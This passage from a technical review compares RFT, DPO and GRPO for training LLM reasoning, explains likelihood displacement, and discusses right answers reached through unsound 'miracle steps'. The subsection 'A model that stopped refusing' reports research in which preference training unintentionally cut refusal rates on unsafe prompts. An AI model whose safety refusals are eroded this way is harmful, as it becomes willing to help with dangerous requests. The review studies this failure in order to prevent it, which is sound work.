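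The same round raised Llama-3.1-8B only from 25.4% to 25.7%. The model's pass@8 on MATH-500 was 48.2%, so a lack of right answers doesn't explain the small gain. The Llama architecture doesn't explain it either, because Lanchantin, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs*, raised the instruction-tuned version of the same model from 47.4% to 53.7% on MATH-500 with ordinary offline DPO. They started from a stronger checkpoint and used a much larger set of problems, and either could explain the difference.

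Tu and colleagues then ran six rounds on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, using 8,000 of the harder MATH problems. They raised the sampling temperature from 0.7 to 1.0 after the third round and to 1.2 for the last, because accuracy had nearly stopped improving. They call the result DPO-VP, for "verifiable pairs", and compare it with other models trained from the same starting point:

| Model | Method | MATH-500 | Minerva Math | OlympiadBench | AMC23 | AIME 2024 | Average |
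|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| before training | – | 64.8 | 15.4 | 25.6 | 37.5 | 16.7 | 32.0 |
| DPO-VP | DPO | 74.8 | 35.3 | 36.9 | 67.5 | 26.7 | 48.2 |
| DPO-R1-Zero | DPO | 76.8 | 30.9 | 37.9 | 62.5 | 26.7 | 47.0 |
| PURE-VR | reinforcement learning | 79.8 | 36.8 | 41.9 | 60.0 | 20.0 | 47.7 |
| SimpleRL-Zero | reinforcement learning | 77.2 | 33.5 | 37.6 | 62.5 | 33.3 | 48.8 |

The averages are close, but they give AMC23 and AIME, which have only 40 and 30 problems, the same weight as the larger benchmarks. PURE-VR beat DPO-VP on all three larger benchmarks, by 5.0, 1.5 and 5.0 points. DPO-VP has the higher average because it solved three more AMC23 problems and two more AIME problems. Tu and colleagues copied the SimpleRL-Zero and DPO-R1-Zero scores from those projects' own reports. DPO improved the model a great deal, but the best reinforcement learning result is still higher on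 MATH-500 and OlympiadBench.

Lanchantin and colleagues isolated the effect of fresh samples by keeping the model, problems and verifier the same and changing only how often the copy of the model that generates solutions received the latest weights. Offline DPO, which never refreshes the copy, scored 53.7% on MATH-500. Refreshing it every 100 updates gave 58.9%, every ten updates 57.2%, and after every update 58.7%. GRPO scored 58.1%. The standard errors were 1.1 to 1.6 points, so the last four scores are indistinguishable, but all are clearly higher than offline DPO's. The pattern was the same on the NuminaMath test problems.

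In that experiment, the choice between DPO and GRPO made little difference once DPO had reasonably fresh data, which did not have to be fully on-policy. Using more of each batch, either by pairing every right solution with every wrong one or by adding the GRPO loss to the DPO loss, did no better than using one random pair. But DPO training often diverged suddenly, and its solutions sometimes became drastically shorter when the reference model stayed fixed while the policy changed.

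### One large draw against 300 small ones

Rejection sampling looks much worse in a comparison from October 2026. Chaudhry (2026), in *Is It RL or Data?*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base to answer puzzles about sets of integers. In one puzzle, the model must take the integers from 3 to 51, keep the multiples of 8, square them, reverse the digits of each square, and give the lower median, which is 652. Every answer is a single integer, so it can be checked exactly.

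For RFT, Chaudhry sampled 192 solutions per problem from the base model all at once and fine-tuned on the correct ones. GRPO ran for 300 steps, each with eight problems and eight new solutions per problem. On 100 problems, each method therefore sampled 19,200 solutions. Both trained with LoRA, which freezes the model's original weights and trains a small set of added ones.

Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses, predictions and success criterion before training. The main comparison used 73 "curated" problems, meaning those the base model had solved in one to seven of eight attempts. The table gives accuracy on 300 new puzzles, averaged over three seeds, when the model always picks its most likely next token. The base model scored 67.3%.

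| Training problems | Samples: RFT | Samples: GRPO | RFT | GRPO | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73 curated | 14,016 | 19,200 | 66.9 | 77.8 | 10.9 |
| 100 easy | 19,200 | 19,200 | 65.9 | 74.3 | 8.4 |
| 100 mixed | 19,200 | 19,200 | 69.6 | 78.8 | 9.2 |

GRPO sampled more solutions in the curated comparison, but it led by similar amounts in the other two comparisons, where the budgets match. Chaudhry added those two after seeing the test results. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero in all three comparisons.

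Chaudhry tried nine combinations of settings for RFT on each set of problems but used a single published recipe for GRPO, so tuning doesn't explain GRPO's lead. Most of GRPO's gain on the mixed and curated sets came from the hardest third of the test puzzles. The base model solved 29% of these, the RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%.

A solution that reached 4,352 tokens counted as wrong, and GRPO's models reached this limit more often because their answers were longer. Chaudhry therefore recalculated the scores, counting every RFT answer that reached the limit as right and every GRPO answer that reached it as wrong. GRPO still led by 6.0 to 7.8 points. On a second test with longer puzzles, 20% to 55% of GRPO's answers reached the limit, so Chaudhry draws no conclusion from that test.

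Two control runs replaced GRPO's reward. Accuracy fell to 47.7% with random rewards. It was 63.7% when the model was rewarded for stating any final answer, right or wrong, compared with 78.7% in the matching run with correct rewards. So learning the format doesn't account for GRPO's gain.

Learning the answer format may account for RFT's gains. When the models sampled at a temperature of 1.0, RFT raised accuracy from 42.5% to between 51% and 54%, but the format reward alone raised it to 60.3%. The format control also matched GRPO on GSM8K, at 93.2%, so the small gains there are weak evidence of better reasoning. Each control used only one seed.

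Chaudhry also tested whether GRPO's advantage comes from problem selection, as the ablation by Xiong and colleagues suggests. The curated set contains only problems that GRPO could learn from at the start of training. Chaudhry predicted that training RFT on this set would recover most of GRPO's advantage, but RFT scored 2.7 points lower with the curated set than with the full mixed set. This is weak evidence that curation hurts RFT, because scoring the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by 2.3 points. But it shows that filtering the problems once was not enough to recover most of the advantage. GRPO's filter also changes during training. On the mixed set, the share of groups with identical rewards, which GRPO filters out, rose from under 30% to more than 60%.

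When RFT was run in three rounds, each sampling from the model trained in the round before, it reached 70.1% on the curated problems. This recovered 3.2 points of the 10.9-point difference, but the three-round version also made more updates and trained on more solutions.

With 64 attempts per puzzle, the base model solved 98% of the first 100 test puzzles, and the GRPO models solved about 96%. GRPO made right answers far more frequent, but it didn't solve any puzzles that the base model couldn't. The base model left only two puzzles unsolved, so the test could hardly have detected new abilities.

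### Code verifiers and agents

In *Aletheia*, Venkatkrishna, Paul and Gurevych (2026) compared the methods on a different kind of reasoning. Their models are given two to five programs and must reason about them, then pick the only one that passes all the tests. They trained three sizes of a Qwen2.5 model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with 781 updates in every run. The table gives accuracy averaged over four test sets, and the largest model's training compute per update. Guessing would average 32.1% on these test sets.

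| Method | New samples | Wrong traces | 1.5B | 7B | 14B | Cost at 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on right traces | never | no | 18.7 | 39.9 | 58.6 | – |
| DPO | never | yes | 21.1 | 55.9 | 73.9 | $7.09 |
| RAFT | every update | no | 32.3 | 52.7 | 67.2 | $12.91 |
| GRPO, larger batches | every four updates | yes | 39.0 | 55.5 | 75.3 | $31.14 |
| GRPO | every update | yes | 44.4 | 65.1 | 80.5 | $36.99 |

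Fresh samples mattered most for the smallest model. GRPO led offline DPO by 23 points at 1.5 billion parameters and by fewer than seven at 14 billion. The smallest DPO model often failed to finish and gave a readable answer only 43% of the time, so its score reflects these failures as much as its judgement of code.

Training on wrong traces gave a steadier benefit. RAFT and GRPO both sampled new traces after every update, but only GRPO also trained on the wrong ones, and it led by 12 to 13 points at every model size. RAFT's score also depended heavily on how many right traces it kept per problem. The 14-billion-parameter model scored 51.2% when it trained on every right trace. Keeping at most five of the 16 traces per problem raised this to 67.2%, because easy problems no longer supplied most of the data.

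The differences between the methods were smaller when the trained models were used to choose between programs. Each model picked one of 16 programs for each of 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. GRPO's largest model picked a correct program for 24.8% of the problems, DPO's for 23.8% and RAFT's for 23.3%, compared with 15.6% for random choice and 26.2% for running the tests. The margin of error is about 2.6 points. Each training run also used only one seed, and the DPO pairs included traces from all three model sizes.

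Sampling whole attempts takes a lot of computation for agents, which act over many turns. *Agentic-DPO* (Chen and Yuille, 2026) avoids most of this computation by starting from expert demonstrations. At each step of a demonstration, the model proposes four possible next actions but never carries them out. The method discards any that match the expert's action, then uses the most likely of the rest as the rejected action and the expert's as the preferred one. An added SFT loss keeps the expert's action from becoming less likely.

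On the retail tasks in τ-bench, where an agent serves simulated customers, a nine-billion-parameter model completed 41.4% of the tasks after this training, 40.0% after GRPO and 21.7% after SFT. The 1.4-point lead over GRPO is too small to show that the method is better, but it beat SFT by about 20 points using the same demonstrations. The method needs an expert, and it assumes that any action other than the expert's is worse, which may be false when a task allows several good next steps.

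Failed attempts can help software agents too. Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues (2026) report in *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* that ordinary RFT raised the score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real bug reports, by 2.4 points. The gain was 3.7 points when they also kept the runs that failed the tests and had a second model mark the bad steps. The training text still includes those steps, but the loss skips them, so the model can learn to recover from an error without learning to make it. The extra 1.3 points amount to six or seven of the 500 tasks.

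Developers can also use the methods in sequence. Olmo 3's training, for example, used DPO before reinforcement learning. *Training Long-Context, Multi-Turn Software Engineering Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) first uses rejection sampling to teach an agent to interact correctly with its environment, then improves it further with more than 100 iterations of reinforcement learning.

### Why the results differ

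The main difference between the mathematics and integer-puzzle comparisons is how old the samples were. Xiong and colleagues gave RAFT new solutions in every iteration, whereas Chaudhry's main version of RFT sampled solutions only once, from the base model. Even the three-round version made about 650 updates per round. Lanchantin and colleagues found that refreshing the samples every 100 updates was enough for DPO, so doing the same for RFT might close more of the gap. Chaudhry didn't test this, and notes that the results don't contradict those of Xiong and colleagues.

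In the code experiments, RAFT's traces were as recent as GRPO's, so old samples can't explain the difference in results. Much of it must come from the wrong traces. These may be unusually valuable on this task because a guess picks the right program about a third of the time, which lets many traces with poor reasoning pass the filter. When the same kind of reasoning fails, GRPO can make it less likely, but RAFT can't. Wrong traces may be less valuable on problems whose answer could be any number, because guessing seldom works there.

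The amount and balance of the data also matter. Xiong and colleagues drew on about 860,000 problems, while Chaudhry trained RFT with several passes over solutions to at most 100. Chaudhry also kept every distinct correct solution, and the hard problems, which were 34 of the 100 in the mixed set, supplied only 7.5% of the training examples. GRPO's largest gains were on hard puzzles. The cap that raised RAFT by 16 points on code might have helped RFT here too.

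Tuning probably narrowed the gap in Chaudhry's results, since only RFT had a hyperparameter search. The effect of LoRA is harder to judge. Both methods used it, so it doesn't obviously favour either, but RFT made between 1,664 and 6,920 updates while GRPO made 300, and the two might respond differently to training all the weights. Chaudhry didn't test full-weight training or a second model.

How a model produces its test answers greatly affects how much training seems to help. Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 41.3% on MATH-500 when Xiong and colleagues sampled at a temperature of 1.0, but 64.8% in the evaluation by Tu and colleagues. A method that only makes a model less erratic will seem to help much more when the starting score is lower. But this doesn't explain why GRPO's lead varies so much. On Chaudhry's puzzles, its lead over RFT was even larger with random sampling, at 17 to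 25 points.

### What the methods cost

DPO saves training time mostly by generating less text. In the pseudocode from *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), GRPO's training loop samples new responses and DPO's does not. Generation is slow because the model produces tokens one at a time, whereas it can process all the tokens of a finished response in parallel.

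Tu and colleagues spent about two thirds of their GPU time generating the preference pairs. They used four A800 GPUs for six rounds, each with two to two and a half hours of sampling and one hour of training, for a total of 72 to 84 GPU-hours. They estimate that one GPU could do the whole job in three days. By their figures, SimpleRL-Zero used 32 H100s for a day and a half, or 1,152 GPU-hours on faster chips, while PURE-VR used eight A100s for a day, or 192 GPU-hours. Their method therefore took less than a tenth of the GPU-hours of SimpleRL-Zero, but more than a third of those of PURE-VR.

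Training the largest code verifier for the full 781 updates cost about $5,500 with DPO, including creating the preference pairs, and $28,900 with GRPO. At 1.5 billion parameters, DPO saved only about a quarter, because creating the dataset cost the same regardless of the size of the model being trained.

Refreshing the samples only occasionally also has a practical advantage. Lanchantin and colleagues point out that if the model that generates the solutions stays the same for 100 updates, it can generate all the solutions for that period in parallel with training.

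Rejection sampling can take more GPU time than GRPO. On Chaudhry's mixed problems, the three RFT runs with the chosen settings took 7.0 GPU-hours in total and the three GRPO runs took 27.1, but searching for RFT's settings took another 22.1. On the easy problems, RFT's three runs took 21.3 GPU-hours even without the search, against 15.5 for GRPO's, because each RFT run trained on nearly 14,000 correct solutions eight times.

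## Why can training make the preferred reasoning less likely?

DPO's loss depends only on the gap between the preferred and rejected log-ratios, so a pair can have the same loss whether the preferred trace has become seven times more likely or 148 times less likely. In practice, the average log-probability of preferred responses often falls during training even as the loss improves, which Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call likelihood displacement in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) reports the same drop in log-probability on held-out test data.

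When both responses in a pair become less likely, other, unlabelled responses must become more likely. On the pens problem, training on A and C could make both less likely. If B gains the probability, the model still gets the right answer. If it goes to a new trace that multiplies 12 by 2, the model gets worse. Razin and colleagues call displacement benign when the responses that become more likely are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic when they are much worse.

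### Preferring "No" and getting "Yes"

Earlier papers had attributed displacement to large datasets, long responses, limited model capacity or the SFT stage before DPO. Razin and colleagues showed that it can occur without any of these. They used DPO to train each model on a single prompt that asked whether it agreed with a statement, with single-token responses. The table gives the largest drop in the preferred token's probability during training, averaged over ten prompts.

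| Model | Preferred over rejected | Preferred token's probability | Gained, similar meaning | Gained, different meaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.96 → 0.27 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 → 0.01 | another form of "No" | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.77 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 → 0.44 | other forms of "no" | "yes", "Yeah" |
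| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 → 0.03 | other forms of "yes" | – |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 → 0.39 | other forms of "sure" | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |

The largest fall in probability occurred in Llama-3-8B, but it was harmless because the tokens that gained most were "yes" with different capitals or spacing. The harmful cases all came from pairs whose two tokens meant nearly the same thing.

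This can happen because of how a model scores tokens. The model turns the text so far into a vector called the hidden embedding, and it has a vector for each token in its vocabulary, called the token's unembedding. A token's score is the dot product of the two, and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities. DPO moves the hidden embedding in the direction of the preferred token's unembedding minus the rejected token's unembedding.

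Suppose the token vectors are (−2, 0) for "No", (−3, 1) for "Never" and (2, 0) for "Yes", with the first coordinate standing for agreement. A small step in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (1, −1), changes the scores of "No", "Never" and "Yes" in proportion to −2, −4 and +2. The gap between "No" and "Never" widens as intended, but "Yes" gains most, because "Never" is the stronger denial and subtracting it gives a direction that points towards agreement. If the model starts at 85% "No", 5% "Never" and 10% "Yes", the average change in score, weighted by these probabilities, is −1.7. The score of "No" falls by more than that, so "No" loses probability.

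Training also changes the token vectors, which in this one-token setting always raises the preferred token's probability. Razin and colleagues prove that the preferred token can't become less likely if the hidden embedding stays fixed. Displacement occurs when the movement of the hidden embedding lowers that probability by more than the change in the token vectors raises it.

### A similarity score for whole responses

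In a longer response, every position has its own hidden embedding. Razin and colleagues add these up and define the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score as

CHES = H_w · H_l − H_w · H_w

H_w is the sum of the hidden embeddings over all positions in the preferred response, and H_l is the same sum for the rejected one. The first term measures how closely the two responses' embeddings align. The more they align, the more training against the rejected response also lowers the probability of the preferred one. The second term measures how much training towards the preferred response raises its own probability. A high score therefore predicts displacement.

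The CHES score simplifies a theorem in which every pair of positions has its own coefficient, which depends on the model's next-token probabilities. It sets all the coefficients to one. This is a rough approximation, since on average just over 69% of them were positive in the models tested, but it worked well. Razin and colleagues ranked the preference pairs in two chat datasets by their scores and trained models on 512 pairs from each of five points in the ranking. Preferred responses lost more probability in the higher-scoring subsets and gained probability in the lowest-scoring ones. Edit distance, the number of changes needed to turn one response into the other, didn't predict displacement.

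Trace length has a large effect on the score. If every position had the same unit-norm embedding, the score would be n_w(n_l − n_w). A 2,000-token preferred trace and an 8,000-token rejected one would then score 12 million, and swapping the labels would change the score to −48 million. When filtering data, Razin and colleagues therefore divide the first term by n_w n_l and the second by n_w², which makes both scores zero in this example.

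The effect of length matters to developers who want shorter reasoning and so train on pairs in which a short trace is preferred to a long one. *ChainPrune* (2026) reports that reasoning performance declines when DPO and SimPO are used with such pairs, and attributes this to the log-probabilities of the two traces rising and falling together. Length can't be the whole cause, because SimPO already averages log-probability over tokens.

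### A model that stopped refusing

The most serious case in *Unintentional Unalignment* concerns safety training. For each unsafe prompt, Razin and colleagues sampled two responses from the model they were about to train, and preferred refusals to answers that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model's scores determined which was preferred. For more than 70% of the prompts, both responses were refusals.

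DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate of Llama-3-8B-Instruct from 74.4% to 33.4% on the training prompts, and that of Gemma-2B-IT from 80.5% to 54.8%. The rates fell similarly on test prompts. The training was meant only to make the models refuse, but making one refusal less likely also makes refusals in general less likely, much as training against "Never" raised the probability of "Yes". Refusal rates fell in the same way when Razin and colleagues trained only on pairs of two harmful answers.

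### Why reasoning pairs are exposed

A correct and an incorrect reasoning trace often share most of their text. In DPO, the gradients from the two traces cancel on a shared opening. The risk of making the preferred trace less likely therefore comes after the traces diverge, when they may continue with the same words in slightly different contexts.

Suppose traces A and C both continue with the word "so" after their calculation. The model writes "so" 90% of the time after the right calculation, but only 50% of the time after the wrong one, where it might write "wait" instead. DPO pushes "so" up in A and down in C. The push on a token is proportional to one minus its probability, so the upward push has strength 0.1 and the downward push 0.5. If the two hidden embeddings have length one and a dot product of 0.9, the combined effect on the log-probability of "so" in A, through the token vectors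 alone, is proportional to

(2 × 0.1 × 0.1) − 0.9 × (2 × 0.1 × 0.5) = −0.07

The factor of 2 is there because there are two options. The model becomes less likely to write "so" after a correct calculation and more likely to write "wait". The bracketed numbers, 0.02 and 0.1, are the kind of coefficients that CHES replaces with one. Their difference matters here because the model was less sure of the wrong trace, which makes the push from that trace stronger.

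Razin and colleagues report that Arka Pal and colleagues showed in 2024 that pairs only a few edits apart can cause displacement in controlled settings. *New Desiderata for Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) describes Pal's paper as motivated by a loss of accuracy on such pairs. Small edits can cause displacement in these settings even though edit distance failed as a general predictor of it. Two refusals with no words in common can still have similar embeddings, while changing one digit in a calculation may or may not alter how the model represents the rest.

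Other pairs in the dataset can also make a preferred response less likely. In an experiment with 64 prompts, *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) found that one gradient step on a single pair raised the probability of the preferred response. When many pairs contributed to the update, their gradients affected related responses to other prompts, which the paper suggests as a cause of displacement. A mathematics dataset contains thousands of solutions that share phrases and operations, so similar interference is likely.

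### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, give a different explanation, based on the softmax. Suppose the most likely next token has probability 0.90, the preferred one 0.09 and the rejected one 0.01. Training against the rejected token lowers its score and raises every other score in proportion to that token's probability. After a step of size one, the probabilities are 0.956, 0.043 and 0.002. The rejected token lost less than 0.01, but the preferred token lost more than half its probability, all of it to the most likely token. They call this the squeezing effect, and it is worst when the rejected token is already unlikely, because the step then lowers its score with nearly full strength even though it has almost no probability left to lose.

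To test this, they ran DPO on chat preferences with models of up to 2.8 billion parameters and tracked many kinds of response, including paraphrases of the preferred and rejected ones. Nearly all became less likely. They then summed the log-probability of the model's most likely next token at each position in the preferred response. This total rose from −113 to −63 over eight epochs, faster than the log-probability of the preferred responses had risen during SFT. A model that puts this much probability on its most likely tokens may start to repeat phrases.

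Razin and colleagues object that the squeeze disappears when training also pushes the preferred token up. In the example, an equal upward push on the preferred token lowers the favourite's score by exactly as much as the downward push raised it. The probabilities become 0.784, 0.213 and 0.003, so the preferred token gains. The objection is right for two tokens that follow the same text. But after two traces diverge, the two pushes act in different contexts and needn't cancel, so squeezing could still contribute to displacement in long traces.

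### Displacement in reinforcement learning

GRPO trains on traces sampled from the model being trained, so its wrong traces are rarely as unlikely as those in an old dataset, but it still shows a version of the effect. In *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) sampled eight responses per mathematics problem, made a single GRPO update, and measured the change in the log-probability of the right responses. They restored the weights before moving to the next problem. With a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model, the right responses became less likely on a substantial share of problems. With two Qwen models, they often became only slightly more likely. The paper calls both outcomes lazy likelihood displacement.

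The smallest gains came on problems where the wrong responses were nearly right. One problem is to count the odd primes below 30. A wrong response lists the primes correctly but stops its list of odd numbers at 27, so it misses 29 and counts eight instead of nine. GRPO penalises every token in that response, including the correct list of primes. Other wrong responses had the right answer in the wrong format.

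Ignoring wrong responses raised the log-probability of right ones much more on most problems, but the resulting model scored 1.3 points lower on average, consistent with the earlier evidence that penalising wrong answers helps. Deng, Ren and colleagues weaken the penalty only on the tokens in a wrong response whose penalty would most lower the probability of right responses. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) argues for the same approach. With this method, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 0.8 to 2.4 points in all five training runs, but two of the benchmarks have only 30 and 40 problems. On the three larger ones, average accuracy rose in three runs and fell in two, with changes from −1.2 to +0.7 points. The method clearly reduces displacement, but it is doubtful whether it improves reasoning.

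The effect can be much worse in agents. Deng, Li and colleagues (2025) trained models to answer questions by writing search queries and reading the results (*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search*). With ordinary GRPO, all four models' rewards collapsed within 300 steps. In the run they examined most closely, the log-probability of correct responses stayed flat at first while the reward rose. It then declined slowly between about steps 60 and 120, while the reward kept rising, and dropped sharply as the gradients exploded.

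They trace the collapse to two conditions that search makes common. First, wrong responses often begin with a good search. By step 140, the first query in about 60% of them retrieved the same documents as a right response's did, so the penalty also fell on good queries. Second, the model gives lower probability to what it writes after search results, because they are text it didn't write. As in the example with "so" and "wait", lower probability means a stronger push. The push also makes right responses less likely, which strengthens the next push.

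Their remedy adds a penalty whenever an update makes an action less likely in a response that scored at or above its group's average. An action is one turn of the model's own text, such as a search query, and the penalty counts only the tokens that lost probability. Training no longer collapsed when the penalty had enough weight. With it, the 7-billion-parameter base model averaged 48.0% on seven question-answering benchmarks, compared with 35.0% for the best GRPO checkpoint before collapse. The GRPO scores came from an earlier paper with a slightly different set-up, but that alone is unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. The experiment supports the claim that falling probabilities drive the collapse, but the penalty also slows the policy's changes in general, which could itself stabilise training.

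### Comparing the remedies

An NLL term pushes the preferred response up throughout training. Pal and colleagues' method, DPO-Positive, adds a push only when the preferred response has become less likely than under the reference model. From the description by Razin and colleagues, its margin is

β(u_w − u_l − λ max(0, −u_w))

With β = 0.1 and λ = 1, log-ratios of +2 for the preferred response and −3 for the rejected one still give a loss of 0.474. For log-ratios of −5 and −10, the margin falls from 0.5 to zero and the loss rises from 0.474 to 0.693, the same as if the model had learned nothing from the pair. The two cases no longer have the same loss, although the preferred response can still lose probability.

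| Remedy | What it changes | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| NLL term | always pushes the preferred response up | imitates the preferred response, faults included |
| DPO-Positive | pushes it up once it falls below the reference | another weight to tune |
| Filtering by CHES | removes pairs that are too similar | discards most of the data |
| Fresh on-policy pairs | makes rejected responses less unlikely | doesn't make the pairs less similar |
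| SFT on both responses first | makes rejected responses less unlikely | first teaches the model to write them |
| Early stopping | limits how far probabilities can fall | also limits learning |

For reasoning, the NLL term has the strongest evidence. Pang and colleagues found that adding it to DPO raised the GSM8K score by 11.3 points. In the refusal experiment, an NLL term prevented the fall in refusals, but filtering raised the refusal rate more. Razin and colleagues filtered the data by keeping only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-normalised scores. Keeping up to 15% gave similar results, but refusal rates fell again when they kept more.

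Filtering may not work as well for reasoning. Most of the discarded refusal pairs held two responses of the same kind, so the model learned little about refusing from them. But two similar mathematics traces with different answers can be the most informative pair in the dataset, because they isolate the mistake. Keeping only 5% of Pang and colleagues' first-round pairs would also leave fewer than 3,000.

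Fresh pairs address the squeezing effect but not the similarity between responses. Ren and Sutherland argue that on-policy sampling helps because it avoids strong pushes on very unlikely text. But the pairs that made Llama refuse less were on-policy at the start of training, and displacement also occurs in GRPO, which samples new traces throughout. Fresh pairs may be useful for other reasons, but they don't reliably prevent displacement.

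Ren and Sutherland's remedy is to run SFT on both the preferred and the rejected responses before DPO. After four epochs of DPO, the resulting model's responses beat those of the standard pipeline in 69% of comparisons judged by ChatGPT and 60% of those judged by Claude. After six epochs, the win rates were 67% and 54%. These comparisons were of chat responses, however, and for reasoning this SFT stage would train the model on wrong solutions. Ren and Sutherland also warn that running DPO for too long makes even the desired outputs less likely, which is a reason to stop early, as Olmo 3's developers do.

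*Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex $f$-Divergences* (2026) replaces the KL divergence in DPO's objective with other measures of distance from the reference model. *Sharpness-Aware Minimization in Logit Space Efficiently Enhances Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) keeps DPO's loss but changes the optimiser. It attributes squeezing to errors that grow fastest in the directions where the loss curves most sharply, and uses sharpness-aware minimisation, an existing technique that favours flatter regions of the loss.

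### When a falling probability does no harm

A correct reasoning trace can become much less likely while the model's output barely changes, because the same solution can be worded in a vast number of ways. If each token in a 5,000-token trace becomes 0.1% less likely, the whole trace becomes about 150 times less likely, yet the model would write nearly the same text as before. It could even have become more likely to get the decisive step right. Razin and colleagues suggest that almost any displacement is catastrophic in mathematics because only a few responses are correct, but that reason applies to final answers and not to whole traces.

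Accuracy can also improve while the preferred traces become less likely, as happened when Pang and colleagues trained on GSM8K without the NLL term. A falling log-probability is therefore a reason to check accuracy on new problems, but it doesn't prove that training has harmed the model.

Sometimes the preferred response should become less likely. In delta learning, it may come from a model weaker than the student, and raising its probability would make the student more like that model. A strong NLL term would probably have hurt Olmo 3, since further SFT on the preferred traces lowered its scores.

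## What else can the reasoning pick up that nobody asked for?

A verifier's mark or a preference label gives one bit of information about a trace that may be thousands of tokens long. Training then reinforces whatever tends to occur in traces with favourable labels. This includes good reasoning, but it can also include faulty steps that happened to lead to a correct answer, a certain length, or patterns typical of the model that wrote the text.

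### Right answers from unsound steps

Any method that relies on an answer check can reward trace D, which reaches the right answer through a lucky subtraction. A preference pair that ranks D above C is especially harmful, because training on it makes C's correct opening less likely and a pointless subtraction more likely.

Researchers call a solution like D a false positive. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning*, had people check solutions with right answers step by step for missing steps, misused theorems, wrong calculations and misread problems. They found false positives in every model and dataset they tried, and more on harder problems. On AIME problems, a general 70-billion-parameter Llama model had a higher false-positive rate than a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model specialised in mathematics. They did not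 test models that write long reasoning traces. They argue that self-training picks up these solutions and teaches answers instead of methods, but did not test this.

In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base by reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 otherwise. They then sorted 131 flaws in its right-answer solutions into six types. The most common, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Another 22 were numerical coincidences, and Trace D would belong with these. A further 21 were "miracle steps", where a confused derivation suddenly continues with the correct expression.

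Given 1,024 attempts per problem, this model reached the right answer at least once on about 58% of AIME 2024 problems but produced a sound solution on only 26.7%. AIME answers are integers from 0 to 999, so a program guessing at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. Pass@k at large k is therefore a poor measure of reasoning on such problems. This weakens some of the comparisons in earlier sections, including the AIME results at k = 256 from Zhu and colleagues.

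Guessing doesn't explain the miracle steps, however. The model had most likely seen some of these answers in pre-training and jumped to them when its derivation failed, and an answer-only reward reinforces that jump. When Mang and colleagues made the model answer without any reasoning, the right answer was among its 64 most likely candidates for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the benchmark, whereas 64 random guesses would cover only 6.4% of AIME's possible answers. The right answer was among the 64 for 83% of problems with miracle steps, against 63% for other false positives, though this is only a correlation.

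The same flaws appeared in the strongest models of 2025. On 32 selected problems, 4 of GPT-5's 29 right answers were false positives, and so were 12 of o4-mini's 25. These rates aren't typical, because Mang and colleagues chose problems on which every right answer from their own model had come from unsound reasoning.

### Does training on answers make the steps sounder?

RLVR has the same blind spot as RFT and verifier-labelled DPO, since all three can use the same marks. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, argue that it favours correct reasoning anyway. Let p be the share of sampled traces that are sound, α the chance that a sound trace ends in the right answer, and β the chance that an unsound one does (this β has nothing to do with DPO's). If σ is the standard deviation of the rewards,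 the average GRPO advantages in a large group are

sound traces: (1 − p)(α − β)/σ

unsound traces: −p(α − β)/σ

As long as α is larger than β, sound traces gain on average and unsound ones lose. On the pens problem, A and B are sound, so p is 0.55, α is 1 and β is 0.10/0.45, or 0.22. The averages are +0.73 for sound traces and −0.90 for unsound ones.

The second average is negative only because of C. Trace D gets +0.73, the same as A. Once C is gone, every remaining unsound trace ends in the right answer, so α equals β and training no longer favours sound reasoning. One ideal round of rejection sampling removes C and leaves D's share of the right answers unchanged.

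Wen and colleagues expect β to fall during training. But selecting by answers raises β on a single problem, so any fall has to come from training on other problems. If three pens cost $5, the right answer is 20, but subtracting 4 from 12 still gives 8. Subtracting for no good reason fails on most problems, so training on a wide variety of them should discourage it. This applies to RFT and DPO as much as to RLVR. The dangerous false positives are those whose method works on most of the training problems but fails elsewhere.

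Online reinforcement learning may also help by narrowing the range of solutions. In the earlier calculation with exact policy gradients, trace A gained probability at the expense of the other right traces, which raised the share of right answers reached by sound reasoning from 85% to 94%. But this happened only because the most likely right trace was sound. If the model had initially favoured the lucky subtraction, the same process would have reinforced that instead.

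To test their theory, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by RLVR, using a stricter form of pass@k that counts an attempt only if the answer is correct and a judge model accepts the reasoning. On ordinary pass@k, the base model caught up as k grew and sometimes overtook the trained one. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed ahead on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 at every k up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the base model's training data ended. The difference was less clear on MATH-500 and AMC23, and there was no improvement on Minerva Math, which includes many physics problems.

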